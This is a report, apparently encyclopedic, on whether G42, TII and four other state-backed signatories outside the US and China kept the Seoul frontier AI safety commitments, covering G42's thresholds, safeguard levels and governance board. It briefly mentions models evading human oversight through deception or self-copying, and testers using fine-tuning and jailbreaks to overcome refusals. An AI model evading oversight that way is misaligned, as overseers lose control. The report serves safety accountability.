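# Frontier safety commitments by state-backed AI companies outside the United States and China

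## What the Seoul commitments require

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) are eight voluntary promises by companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. The companies promised to test their most capable models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control over an AI system. They also promised to decide in advance how much risk would be too much, and to hold a model back if they could not keep the risk below that level. Each company was to publish a safety framework explaining all this in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

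Twenty companies have signed the commitments, and fourteen of them are American or Chinese. The other six are G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics in South Korea, Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada. Each of the six has a material tie to its home state. They made the same promise on the same day, but their records since then differ a good deal, so comparing them is a small test of whether state backing affects how a company treats a safety promise made to governments.

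### Signatories and deadline

The Seoul summit followed the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The UK government's press release at the time, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists sixteen signatories. Based on the home countries in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*, nine were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) and one, Zhipu.ai, was Chinese. The other six are the companies named above, so more than a third of the original signatories came from outside the United States and China. The hosts promoted this geographic range as a world first. South Korea co-hosted the summit and was home to two signatories. France, home to Mistral, was to host the summit that served as the deadline for the promise.

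Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, when the UK government added them to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia and Magic, which are American, and MiniMax and 01.AI, which are Chinese. The number of signatories from outside the United States and China therefore remained six.

The signatories agreed to publish their frameworks "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", which opened on 10 February 2025. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, treats that day as the deadline. This gave the original sixteen signatories, including all six companies examined here, almost nine months to publish, while the four that joined later had three days.

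### The eight undertakings

The eight commitments fall under three outcomes: managing risk (I to V), accountability (VI) and transparency (VII and VIII). The full text is in AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Undertaking I commits companies to assessing the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should consider what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it, how well the safeguards work, and the results of internal and external evaluations.

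Undertaking II concerns thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk, set in advance, at which a company must add safeguards or stop. Signatories are to define the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, check whether a model has passed that point, and monitor how close it is. They should explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. They can base a threshold on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the context of use. The only general condition is that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached the threshold, but the wording doesn't specify who must be able to do so.

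Undertaking III requires companies to describe the mitigations that will keep risk within the thresholds, such as changing how the system behaves and strongly securing unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Undertaking IV requires explicit processes for when risk reaches a threshold. Companies may then continue developing or deploying the model only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation can achieve this, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

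A hypothetical example shows how these four commitments fit together. Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that could guide someone with introductory biology training through making a known pathogen. Under I, the company tests the model for that ability. Under II, it compares the result with the threshold. If the model meets or exceeds the threshold, the company applies the mitigations it described under III, perhaps by training the model to refuse such requests, and tests again. Under IV, it proceeds only if it now judges the remaining risk to be below the threshold.

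The company makes the judgment at every step. It can technically satisfy undertaking IV with a threshold so high that no model will reach it soon, or one so vague that nobody could prove a breach. The main protection against this is the requirement for explanations and examples in undertaking II, which works only if the company publishes them.

Once a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, it can no longer withdraw the model or enforce controls on access. The commitments contain no separate rule for such releases, and the security measures in undertaking III apply to unreleased weights. A company that publishes its weights must therefore make the decision under undertaking IV before release. This matters for TII, whose chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, restated its commitment to open-source language models in the UK government announcement.

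The remaining undertakings are looser. Under V, companies keep investing in their ability to carry out I to IV, and they contribute to and take account of emerging best practice and international standards. Under VI, they adhere to I to V, with internal governance arrangements, assigned roles and sufficient resources. Under VII, they are publicly transparent about implementation, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. *AI Seoul Summit*, a Computer Weekly report from the time, identified this exception as a limit on the transparency promise. The exception is wide because the company decides whether it applies. Under VIII, companies explain "how, if at all," outside parties such as governments, academics and the public help assess the risks of their models, the adequacy of the framework and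 their adherence to it, so a company that involves no outside parties could comply by saying so.

Outside the numbered list, the signatories also affirm that they will follow current best practice, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), protection against insider theft, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and public reporting of what a model can and cannot do. They reserve the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they say so publicly and give reasons.

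The right to revise is sensible in a young field, but it also lets a company weaken a promise without breaking the commitments, as long as it explains why. By mid-2026 the largest developers were drawing complaints for doing this. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that expert reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development at specified danger thresholds. The six companies covered here should therefore not be judged as if the leading developers had all kept to their first frameworks.

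### The part of the home government

The commitments define a company's home government as the government of the country where it has its headquarters, and they give that government a part to play in three places. In undertaking I, home governments appear among the outside evaluators whose results a company should consider. In undertaking II, they are among the "trusted actors" who should have input into thresholds. In undertaking VII, they are among the trusted actors with whom a company should share the more detailed information that it cannot make public. (Undertaking II also says that thresholds should align with international agreements to which the home government is a party, but this gives the government itself nothing to do.)

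The phrase "as appropriate" qualifies all three, so a company that never showed its government a threshold could reply that it had not found this appropriate. Others have tried to fill the gap. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry body, recommends that frameworks disclose, as appropriate, how the company received input on its thresholds from outside parties such as home governments. A paper published eight months after the summit, Belfield's *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025), suggests that the wording had left much unsettled. Belfield reads undertakings I and VII together and asks which information companies should make public before training begins and which they should give only to trusted actors.

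The day after the companies made their commitments, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union issued a matching statement, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised their "increasing role" in promoting credible external evaluations of frontier models developed in their jurisdictions that could pose severe risks. They also planned to work with companies and others to identify thresholds, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Canada, France, South Korea and the UAE all signed, so every home government of the six companies accepted some responsibility for the tasks that the companies' commitments assign to governments. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul* presents the two documents as parts of one plan, in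 which companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model and countries would jointly determine where risks become severe.

The undertakings on outside evaluation and confidential disclosure make most sense if the home government is independent of the company. If the government owns the company, or finances it as a national champion, a disclosure under undertaking VII may go to a party with its own interest in a quick release. But a government that owns the company can obtain information and stop a project without any voluntary commitment, which an ordinary regulator often cannot. The Seoul text does not distinguish between state-backed companies and others, and it does not require the officials who receive safety information to be independent of those who fund or own the developer.

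The Seoul commitments do not name any body to check compliance or set any penalty for a company that does not comply. The "appointed body" in undertaking VII receives information but has no stated duty to judge it. There was already reason to doubt promises of this kind. Computer Weekly noted a Politico report of April 2024 that three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to give the UK's AI Safety Institute access to models before release had yet to do so. The magazine asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and a spokesperson answered that the agreements "speak for themselves". Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

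In practice, non-profits, researchers and journalists check whether companies keep the commitments, and they can see only what a company publishes. A company that publishes nothing harms its reputation and perhaps its relations with governments, but the Seoul text sets no penalty.

### Which models the commitments cover

The commitments cover only "frontier AI", meaning very capable general-purpose models and systems that can handle many kinds of task and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, written for the earlier Bletchley summit, used nearly the same sentence but compared models with "today's" most advanced ones. The Seoul version drops "today's" and adds systems to models.

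This test is relative, so the bar rises whenever a leading laboratory releases a better model. It includes no computing power threshold or list of dangerous abilities. A model that qualified in May 2024 might fall far short two years later, even if it could still help a malicious user do the same things. Read strictly, the definition covers a handful of developers at any time, and a company some way behind them can argue that none of its models are covered. However, the promise to publish a framework has a deadline and no separate capability condition, and all sixteen original signatories accepted it.

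The commitments do not define "severe risk" either. The ministerial statement issued the following day comes closest, giving two examples: a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors develop, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, for instance through deception or by copying itself without permission. The distinction between severe risks and other harms matters for some of the six companies, because a document about biased outputs, data protection or offensive content may be a good policy but not the framework the company promised.

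### Four kinds of tie to the state

"State-backed" can mean anything from a government laboratory to a private firm with a friendly minister, so the word is of little use unless the tie is named. Four kinds are relevant here:

- ownership or control, where a public body holds shares, appoints the leadership or runs the organisation outright;
- public money or computing power, including grants, public investment and subsidised access to data centres;
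- public contracts, where the state is a customer;
- official selection or diplomatic support, where the state picks the company for a national programme or promotes it abroad.

The Seoul documents do not cover ownership or funding, so the entries below rely on widely reported facts about each company. Each entry names one tie to a state, even where a company has several.

| Company | Home country | Kind of tie | The tie |
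|---|---|---|---|
| TII | UAE | Ownership or control | Research arm of the Abu Dhabi government's Advanced Technology Research Council |
| G42 | UAE | Ownership or control | Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, is a shareholder; the UAE's national security adviser is chairman |
| Naver | South Korea | Official selection | The science ministry chose a team led by its cloud subsidiary in 2025 for a national programme to build Korean AI models |
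| Samsung | South Korea | Ownership, without control | The National Pension Service, a public fund, holds a minority stake |
| Mistral | France | Public money | Bpifrance, the state investment bank, is an investor |
| Cohere | Canada | Public money or computing power | The federal government announced up to C$240 million in 2024 towards computing capacity |

These ties give governments very different degrees of control. TII is part of the state, and the Abu Dhabi authorities could presumably order it to publish a framework. A pension fund's holding in Samsung gives Korean officials no comparable power. Cohere and Mistral fall in between. Their governments have put money into them and gained some influence, but private founders and investors are prominent in both.

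The definition also covers companies outside the six. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell services to the US government, so they would count as state-backed under the third heading. State backing in this sense is a matter of degree, so comparing the six with the American signatories does not separate companies with government backing from companies without it.

### Measuring what the companies did

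Publishing a safety framework is easily confused with implementing it. A company publishes when it issues a framework that addresses severe risks, whatever the framework's quality. It implements the framework when it does what the document says, as shown by evaluations, reports, audits or release decisions. A company can publish a framework and ignore it, or run careful tests without publishing one. In the second case, it has broken its Seoul commitment but may be no more dangerous than other companies.

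The main measure of which companies have published a safety framework is an index kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and that introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. The December 2025 version of the index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sorts the twenty signatories into three groups. Twelve had published a framework, including G42, Naver and Cohere. Six had not, including Mistral and TII. The third group was IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. METR updates the index as companies publish, and an earlier version listed Nvidia as having no framework and xAI's document as a draft.

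METR states that listing a document is not an endorsement of its substance, so a place in the index shows only that the document was published. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which of nine elements each of the twelve frameworks contains. The elements include capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting development or deployment.

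Sources sometimes disagree on whether a company has published a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), from a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, lists Zhipu (under its newer name, Z.ai) as having published one, but METR does not. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter standard. Soon after the deadline, it judged that most of the sixteen companies had not met every part of the commitments, and its examples included Meta, which METR's index lists as having published a framework.

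Implementation is much harder to measure. The Future of Life Institute tried to measure it for eight large developers, none of them among the six. It rated xAI's framework as substantially implemented, but it relied on the company's own answers to a survey, which are weak evidence of implementation. xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, yet it had then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits. This does not necessarily contradict the rating, which requires only that most of the policy be in operation.

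The Grok example comes from the second yardstick, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the non-profit SaferAI. It scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in four dimensions. Risk identification covers how a company finds and models possible harms. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and how it turns that into measurable thresholds. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and risk governance who decides, who checks and what the public learns.

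Each criterion has a checklist, one of which covers whether the company has at least described in words the maximum risk it will accept in each domain. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for partial treatment and 50% for moderate treatment, with further steps at 75, 90 and 100%. Firm language such as "we will" scores higher than discretionary language such as "we may consider". One researcher first scored three of the dimensions and a second scored governance, then two others reviewed all the scores for consistency. The overall score is the average of the four dimensions. Anthropic's scores of 26, 21, 41 and 49% give it 34% overall, the highest of the twelve.

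The best framework got only about a third of the marks, but some of the criteria go beyond the Seoul commitments. They come from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the study presents them as an aspiration. They include a dedicated executive risk officer and internal audit, for example, while undertaking VI requires only that companies assign roles, responsibilities and resources. A low score therefore does not in itself mean that a company has breached its commitments. A hypothetical framework that combined the best passage on each criterion from all twelve companies would score 54%, which is perhaps a fairer ceiling than 100%.

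The scores are based only on the text of the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with careful internal practices but a thin document will therefore score too low, while one with a detailed document but poor follow-through will score too high. Outsiders cannot tell the two apart without independent audits. The scores also measure whether a process is present rather than how good it is, so a company can get credit for defining a capability threshold that it has set too high to catch anything, or for promising an audit by a firm without the necessary expertise. Scores also vary between trackers. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which also considers evidence beyond the frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

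Only three of the six companies have a score. The study lists Mistral and TII as having published nothing, and Samsung appears in neither the scored group nor the unpublished one. A missing score is different from a zero and does not show what a company does in private. G42's framework scored 24%, the third-highest result, but the study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework. The scoring was not necessarily lenient, since people who know the criteria are likely to write a document that meets them, but G42's result is less independent than the other eleven.

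## G42: a framework written with outside safety groups

G42 is a technology holding group in Abu Dhabi, with businesses in data centres, cloud computing, health care and language models. It published its safety framework, which METR and SaferAI helped write, on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit opened. The framework is among the more complete of the twelve that signatories have published. It contains dated promises that outsiders can compare with the company's later conduct.

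### Ties to Abu Dhabi

G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. He also chairs MGX, an AI investment company that G42 and Mubadala founded in 2024. G42's shareholders include Mubadala and two American companies, Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake.

The company also works for the state. Core42, its cloud subsidiary, agreed in 2025 to build a cloud system with Microsoft for the Abu Dhabi government, and G42 is building a very large AI data centre campus that the American and Emirati governments announced together that May. G42 therefore has all four kinds of tie to its home state.

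These ties complicate confidential disclosure under undertaking VII. If the company reported a dangerous model to the UAE's security leadership, the report could go to G42's own chairman.

### The two thresholds

G42 has set thresholds for two dangerous abilities, and METR quotes both definitions in its comparison of the published frameworks. A model reaches the biological threshold if it enables someone "with only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon, or if it helps design new biological weapons with much greater potential for damage. It reaches the cyber threshold if it automates "powerful cyber offensive operations" against secured or unsecured targets in a way that could cause critical damage.

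G42 also says it must develop measures for biological design tools, which are models that work with biological data such as protein sequences, and acknowledges that there is less research on these to draw on. These tools are more relevant to G42 than to most language-model companies, since G42 says its interests range from molecular biology to space exploration.

Neither definition contains a number, and it is unclear how much help counts as enabling someone or which operations count as powerful. Stelling and colleagues gave G42 a score of 25% for describing its thresholds in words and 10% for quantifying them. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantifying theirs.

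A bigger problem is that the framework contained less than G42 had promised in its press release. There, G42 (2025) announced thresholds for "autonomous decision-making risks" as well as for biology and cybersecurity. The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) likewise mentioned autonomous operations among the areas G42 would examine. But the initial list of hazardous capabilities that METR quotes includes only biological and cyber capabilities, and G42's online summary of the framework describes autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as potential future additions.

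This leaves G42 without a threshold for loss of human control, although the ministers' statement at Seoul listed evasion of human oversight as one of its two examples of severe risk. Stelling and colleagues gave the company 2% for its safeguards against loss of control. G42 also has no threshold for chemical weapons, which were part of the ministers' other example.

### From a test result to a safeguard

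G42 first runs a model on open-source and in-house benchmarks relevant to a dangerous ability. If the model scores lower on the open-source benchmarks than another developer's model that evaluators have judged definitively below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is also below the threshold.

This saves effort for a company whose models trail the leaders, but G42 needs a suitable model for the comparison. METR notes OpenAI's finding that models like its deep research system, before safeguards, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Such a model is not definitively below G42's biological threshold, so a lower score would not show that a G42 model is below it either. G42 has to compare its models with weaker ones that somebody has tested well, and its own models may surpass these as they improve.

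If the comparison cannot rule out a dangerous ability, G42 moves to in-depth evaluations. Testers use prompt engineering, fine-tuning and software tools to bring out the model's full ability and overcome its refusals. They may test a model in Arabic or Hindi if G42 built it to write in that language. This is sensible because a model that refuses a request in English may comply in another language.

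The safeguards come in two sets of four levels. Deployment mitigation levels protect against misuse by users, including jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). Security mitigation levels protect against theft of the model and its data. The table below combines the aims that METR quotes with the measures in G42's online summary.

| Level | Deployment safeguards | Security safeguards |
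|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards, with nothing new for catastrophic capabilities | Nothing new for catastrophic capabilities; open release is possible |
| 2 | A determined user cannot reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks; real-time monitoring, prompt filtering, detection of unusual behaviour | Theft of the weights or sensitive data is highly unlikely; access controls, red-teaming, simulated attacks |
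| 3 | The model resists sophisticated attempts at misuse; red-teaming, phased rollouts, adversarial testing | The weights and key algorithmic secrets withstand concerted attempts at theft with state support; encryption, access that needs several people's approval |
| 4 | The model resists concerted attempts at misuse with state support | The weights withstand concerted attempts at theft with state support |

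Suppose G42 trains an Arabic-language coding model and wants to sell access to it. The model scores too high on benchmarks for the comparison to clear it. Testers then fine-tune it, give it hacking tools and find that it can break into a simulated electricity company's network and shut off the power without human help. G42 must decide whether this counts as automating "powerful cyber offensive operations" that could cause critical damage. Suppose G42 decides that it does.

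The model now appears to need level 2 safeguards for both deployment and security, since the framework says that once a model reaches a threshold, G42 will define a more advanced one requiring higher levels, such as level 3. Under deployment level 2, even "a determined actor" should not be able to use the model to automate powerful cyberattacks. G42 might therefore filter requests, monitor use in real time and have its testers try jailbreaks until they no longer work reliably. Under security level 2, it must be "highly unlikely" that criminals, terrorists or state-sponsored groups could obtain the weights. Publishing the weights would defeat that aim, and G42's summary mentions open release only at security level 1.

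G42's framework also requires it to pause further development of a model's capabilities if it cannot reach the necessary security level, and to restrict the model's deployment if it cannot reach the necessary deployment level. The first rule is close to the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risk the company cannot reduce. The second is looser, because a company can restrict deployment and still sell the model to selected customers. Stelling and colleagues gave G42 25% for its policy on halting, and the highest score was 50%.

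The scheme has a gap between levels 2 and 3. G42 commits to defining the more advanced threshold only after a model has reached the current one. If a new model were far more dangerous than its predecessor, G42 would have to decide where level 3 begins with the model already finished and awaiting release. Companies set thresholds in advance to avoid making that decision under commercial pressure.

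The higher security levels are also hard to tell apart. Levels 3 and 4 must both withstand concerted, state-supported attempts at theft, and only level 3 mentions algorithmic secrets, so level 4 is if anything narrower. Level 2 already covers state-sponsored thieves. Stelling and colleagues nevertheless gave G42 90%, the highest of the twelve, for matching its thresholds with security goals stated in words. A company can score well on that criterion without explaining what each additional level would achieve.

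### The Frontier AI Governance Board

The Frontier AI Governance Board, made up of four G42 executives, oversees the framework. Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer, leads it. The other members G42 named in its press release are Martin Edelman, its general counsel, Adele O'Herlihy, its head of responsible AI, and Alexander Trafton, its head of technology risk. The board reviews the most capable models for compliance, investigates reports of violations and prepares a plan for responding to them. Serious violations go to G42's Executive Leadership Committee, which also approves any change to the framework.

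Stelling and colleagues found that G42 was the only one of the twelve companies they assessed with a formal risk committee at management level. They gave it 90% on that criterion, where the median was 0%. They also gave G42 90% for the channels through which staff can report concerns, a score only Anthropic matched.

The press release describes the framework as establishing "independent governance mechanisms", but the board is not independent in any ordinary sense, because all four members are G42 executives. Jackson, who leads the review of G42's models, is also chief executive of Inception, the G42 subsidiary that makes the Jais family of Arabic language models. The board can still be useful, since its members know the models and have the authority to delay them, but it would be a stronger check if its leader were not responsible for Inception's products.

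The company's board of directors, which Sheikh Tahnoun chairs, is a different body. Stelling and colleagues gave G42 a score of 0% on whether a committee of directors oversees risk decisions. The state could still influence a release decision through the chairman, but the framework's published procedures would not reveal that influence.

The framework gives the government a limited role. G42 promises to engage with government agencies and regulators on emerging standards, and it scored 90% for sharing information with other companies and public bodies. But it scored 0% for consulting the public or seeking guidance from regulators on how much risk to accept. Every other company also scored 0% except Google DeepMind, which scored 10%. Under the Seoul commitments, however, home governments are expected to have a say on thresholds where appropriate.

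### The SaferAI score

Only Anthropic and OpenAI (33%) scored higher overall than G42's 24%. The table compares G42's marks in the four dimensions with the median mark and the best company's mark in each.

| Dimension | G42 | Median | Best company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 17% | 16% | OpenAI, 32% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 18% | 17% | OpenAI, 28% |
| Risk treatment | 24% | 21% | Anthropic, 41% |
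| Risk governance | 38% | 20% | Anthropic, 49% |

Governance accounts for most of G42's lead over the typical company. With a median mark for governance, G42 would have scored about 20% overall, level with Google DeepMind and just behind Meta. Much of its governance mark comes from the committee, the reporting channels and a promise of "annual external audits to verify compliance with the Framework". Stelling and colleagues gave the audit promise 90%. They gave Anthropic 75% for a roughly annual outside review limited to procedure.

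G42 is weaker on the more technical criteria. It scored 0% for explaining how its evaluations account for improvements that people make to a model after training, for having outsiders repeat its capability tests, and for showing that its deployment safeguards would be good enough. In effect, G42 has described who will make decisions in more detail than how they will know whether a model is dangerous.

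This score is less independent than the others because SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this but do not describe how much SaferAI contributed. SaferAI also designed the test and scored G42 on it. The criteria come from a risk management framework by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos is also one of the study's authors at SaferAI.

The exact rank deserves little weight, because G42 is only three percentage points ahead of Meta and somewhat different judgments on a few criteria could reverse their order. Many of the individual marks are more reliable, since the study publishes the quotation and reasoning behind each one, and anyone can check in the framework's text whether G42 has a risk committee or promises an annual audit.

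METR finds all nine of its common elements in G42's framework, but this is not a fully independent check because METR also helped with the framework. The only other companies with all nine are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, so G42 is the only one from outside the United States and China. The most likely explanation is that outside advice made the framework more complete. The comparison does not show whether G42 would follow it.

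### Follow-through since February 2025

According to its online summary, G42 planned to implement the framework in three phases. In the first six months, it would set up governance and basic security and define dangerous capabilities. In months 6 to 12, it would expand the safeguards, red-teaming and monitoring. After that, it would continue to improve the safeguards, adopt new safety technology and collaborate with outsiders. If the phases are counted from publication, the second began in August 2025 and the third in February 2026.

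Stelling and colleagues quote G42's commitments to annual external audits and to internal reports, at least every six months, that give the governance board and executive committee detailed results of capability evaluations. METR quotes a promise of an annual external review of the framework's adequacy, which would compare G42's practices with industry standards. A company could pass an audit of its compliance with a framework and still fail a review of the framework's adequacy, or the reverse. According to G42's summary, the company will also publish an annual transparency report.

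On this schedule, G42 should have completed at least three internal reports, one compliance audit, one adequacy review and one transparency report by October 2026. The internal reports are for management, so outsiders would not normally see them. The transparency report is the only one of these documents that G42 clearly committed to publishing.

G42 had part of the first phase ready on the day it published the framework, when it announced the governance board and launched the X-Risks Leaderboard, an open platform that measures AI models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. The leaderboard uses safety evaluations from Inception, so G42 had at least some means of testing for the dangers in its framework. The leaderboard is not evidence that G42 applied its own thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

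There is much less evidence on whether G42 kept its later promises. On 12 May 2026, its web page for the framework still offered the document for download and credited SaferAI and METR. The page had no link to an audit, an external review or a transparency report, although the first of each had been due about three months earlier. G42 may have released a report elsewhere, and it could have completed an audit without publishing the findings, so the promises are unverified, not necessarily broken. Still, the page would have been an obvious place to mention an audit if G42 wanted credit for one.

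Once a model reaches a threshold, G42 must update the framework with a more advanced threshold. METR's December 2025 comparison still quotes the original biological and cyber definitions and the promise to write a further threshold later. This also suggests that none of G42's models had reached either threshold by then, but only if G42 was following its own rule.

G42 has continued to release models in the meantime. In September 2025 it and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, a state university in Abu Dhabi, released K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters and open weights. By the framework's logic, an open release belongs at security level 1, so G42 should first have judged or presumed the model to be below both thresholds. It probably was, since it builds on an older open model from the Chinese company Alibaba and is small by the standards of leading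 systems. The university's part in developing K2 Think makes it less clear whether it counts as a G42 model under the framework.

The technical report on K2 Think describes tests of how well the model refuses dangerous requests, resists jailbreaks, stays safe through long conversations, and handles cybersecurity and data protection. These tests are useful, but they do not apply the framework's thresholds. They mainly measure whether the model declines to help, while the thresholds concern what it could do after someone removed its refusals, which anyone who downloads the weights can attempt by fine-tuning. To apply the framework, G42 would need to name the outside model it used for comparison and give both sets of scores, or report an in-depth evaluation.

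Most of the Jais models cannot be used to judge whether G42 follows the framework, because Inception and its partners released them before February 2025. The later ones raise the same question as K2 Think. Even one paragraph in each model's documentation, stating the comparison or the evaluation result, would let outsiders see whether G42 had followed its procedure before the weights became public.

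### American chips and Microsoft's investment

G42 also had a commercial reason to appear trustworthy, especially to Washington. Its plans depend on advanced American chips. In October 2023 the US government extended its licence requirements for such chips to the UAE, partly out of concern that the chips might reach China. In January 2024 the chairman of a congressional committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider restrictions on G42 over its alleged links with Chinese companies. G42 moved away from Chinese hardware and sold its investments in Chinese companies.

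Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Alongside the deal, the two companies made a binding agreement, in consultation with the American and Emirati governments, on how G42 would use and protect the technology. Five weeks later G42 signed the Seoul commitments. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries, including the UAE. G42 published its framework the next month. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales of advanced Nvidia chips to G42 on condition that it met security and reporting requirements.

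This sequence suggests that G42 wrote the framework to show that it follows the same safety practices as American developers, which helps a company that needs export licences and American partners. Working with two respected safety groups was a fairly easy way to do so. The press release supports this reading, because soon after describing the framework it mentions G42's partnerships with Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm, all of them American and most of them chip companies.

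The evidence is circumstantial, however. The framework appeared just before a deadline that G42 had accepted nine months earlier, and companies with no need for an export licence published theirs for the same summit. The publicly stated conditions on chip sales concern security and reporting, and do not include thresholds for biological or cyber capabilities. The Technology Innovation Institute, the other Emirati signatory, was less central to the American chip negotiations and published nothing, which fits the theory but does not prove it. The wish for American chips probably made G42 keener to publish and to seek outside help, but it is less likely to have determined what the framework contains.

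Chip assurances cover whether the chips stay in the approved data centre, who can enter the building, which customers rent the computing power, and whether a Chinese company could use it remotely. A safety framework covers what a trained model can do and who might misuse it. G42 could satisfy one without the other, either by accounting for every chip but releasing a model that helped someone build a biological weapon, or by testing its models thoroughly but letting chips or computing power reach a prohibited customer.

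The two overlap in places. Controls on who can enter a data centre or log in to its systems also make model weights harder to steal, and checks on customers can keep computing power and dangerous models away from some malicious users. Microsoft's announcement of the 2024 agreement also listed responsible AI among its subjects, alongside trade, security and business integrity. But the companies did not publish the agreement's text, so outsiders cannot tell whether it requires any test of a model's dangerous abilities. An American inspector could find G42 fully compliant with a chip licence without learning whether the company had tested its latest model against the biological threshold.

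## Technology Innovation Institute: a government laboratory without a published framework

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), the other signatory in Abu Dhabi, is a government laboratory that develops the Falcon language models. As of April 2026, the date of the latest evidence, it had not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul. It has published a licence, a short list of banned uses and notes on the limits of individual models, which together cover a small part of what a framework would.

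### The institute and the Falcon models

TII is the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), an Abu Dhabi government body. A company profile released by Amazon lists TII's ten research centres, in fields including AI, cryptography and directed energy. TII's legal name ends in "Sole Proprietorship L.L.C.", which means a limited company with a single owner. The state clearly controls TII, but it is less clear how much of TII's budget comes from the council.

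Under the Seoul commitments, TII's home government is the federal government of the UAE rather than Abu Dhabi, the emirate behind the laboratory. The two governments are closely linked in practice. Faisal Al Bannai, ATRC's secretary-general, also advises the UAE's president, who is the ruler of Abu Dhabi. Abu Dhabi also uses the models. According to its Department of Government Enablement, the emirate chose to pilot Falcon models on its online services platform in 2023.

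TII presented its first Falcon model in March 2023. It then built a much larger one before turning to small models, as Capacity's *Inside Falcon* describes. The table lists the main releases.

| Date | Model | Parameters in the largest version |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Falcon | 40 billion |
| September 2023 | Falcon 180B | 180 billion |
| May 2024 | Falcon 2 | 11 billion |
| December 2024 | Falcon 3 | 10 billion |
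| May 2025 | Falcon H1 | 34 billion |
| January 2026 | Falcon-H1-Arabic | 34 billion |
| January 2026 | Falcon H1R | 7 billion |
| October 2026 | Falcon-Emirati | 7 billion |

TII normally releases its models' weights for anyone to download, and its chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, reaffirmed this practice when TII signed the Seoul commitments. The UAE government signed the ministers' statement the next day.

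### Evidence that the framework is missing

METR's December 2025 index and the April 2026 version of the study by Stelling and colleagues both list TII as a signatory without a framework. The two sources are not fully independent, because the study refers readers to METR for a list of frameworks. Still, Stelling and colleagues set out to score every signatory that had a framework, so they had a strong reason to look for a thirteenth.

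There is little evidence from after April. In November 2026 Hakim Hacid, chief researcher at TII's AI centre, gave an interview to the state news agency, WAM, about the institute's models, partnerships and training of researchers. WAM's report, *UAE research innovations strengthen national AI capabilities* (2026), does not mention a safety framework, but such an interview might well have left one out even if one existed.

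TII may have internal procedures. Computer Weekly's *Falcon and beyond* describes its work as spanning "AI safety, evaluation and deployment frameworks". Such research could supply much of the material for a framework, and a state laboratory could also show its test results to officials in private, but neither would amount to publishing a framework.

### Licences, banned uses and model notes

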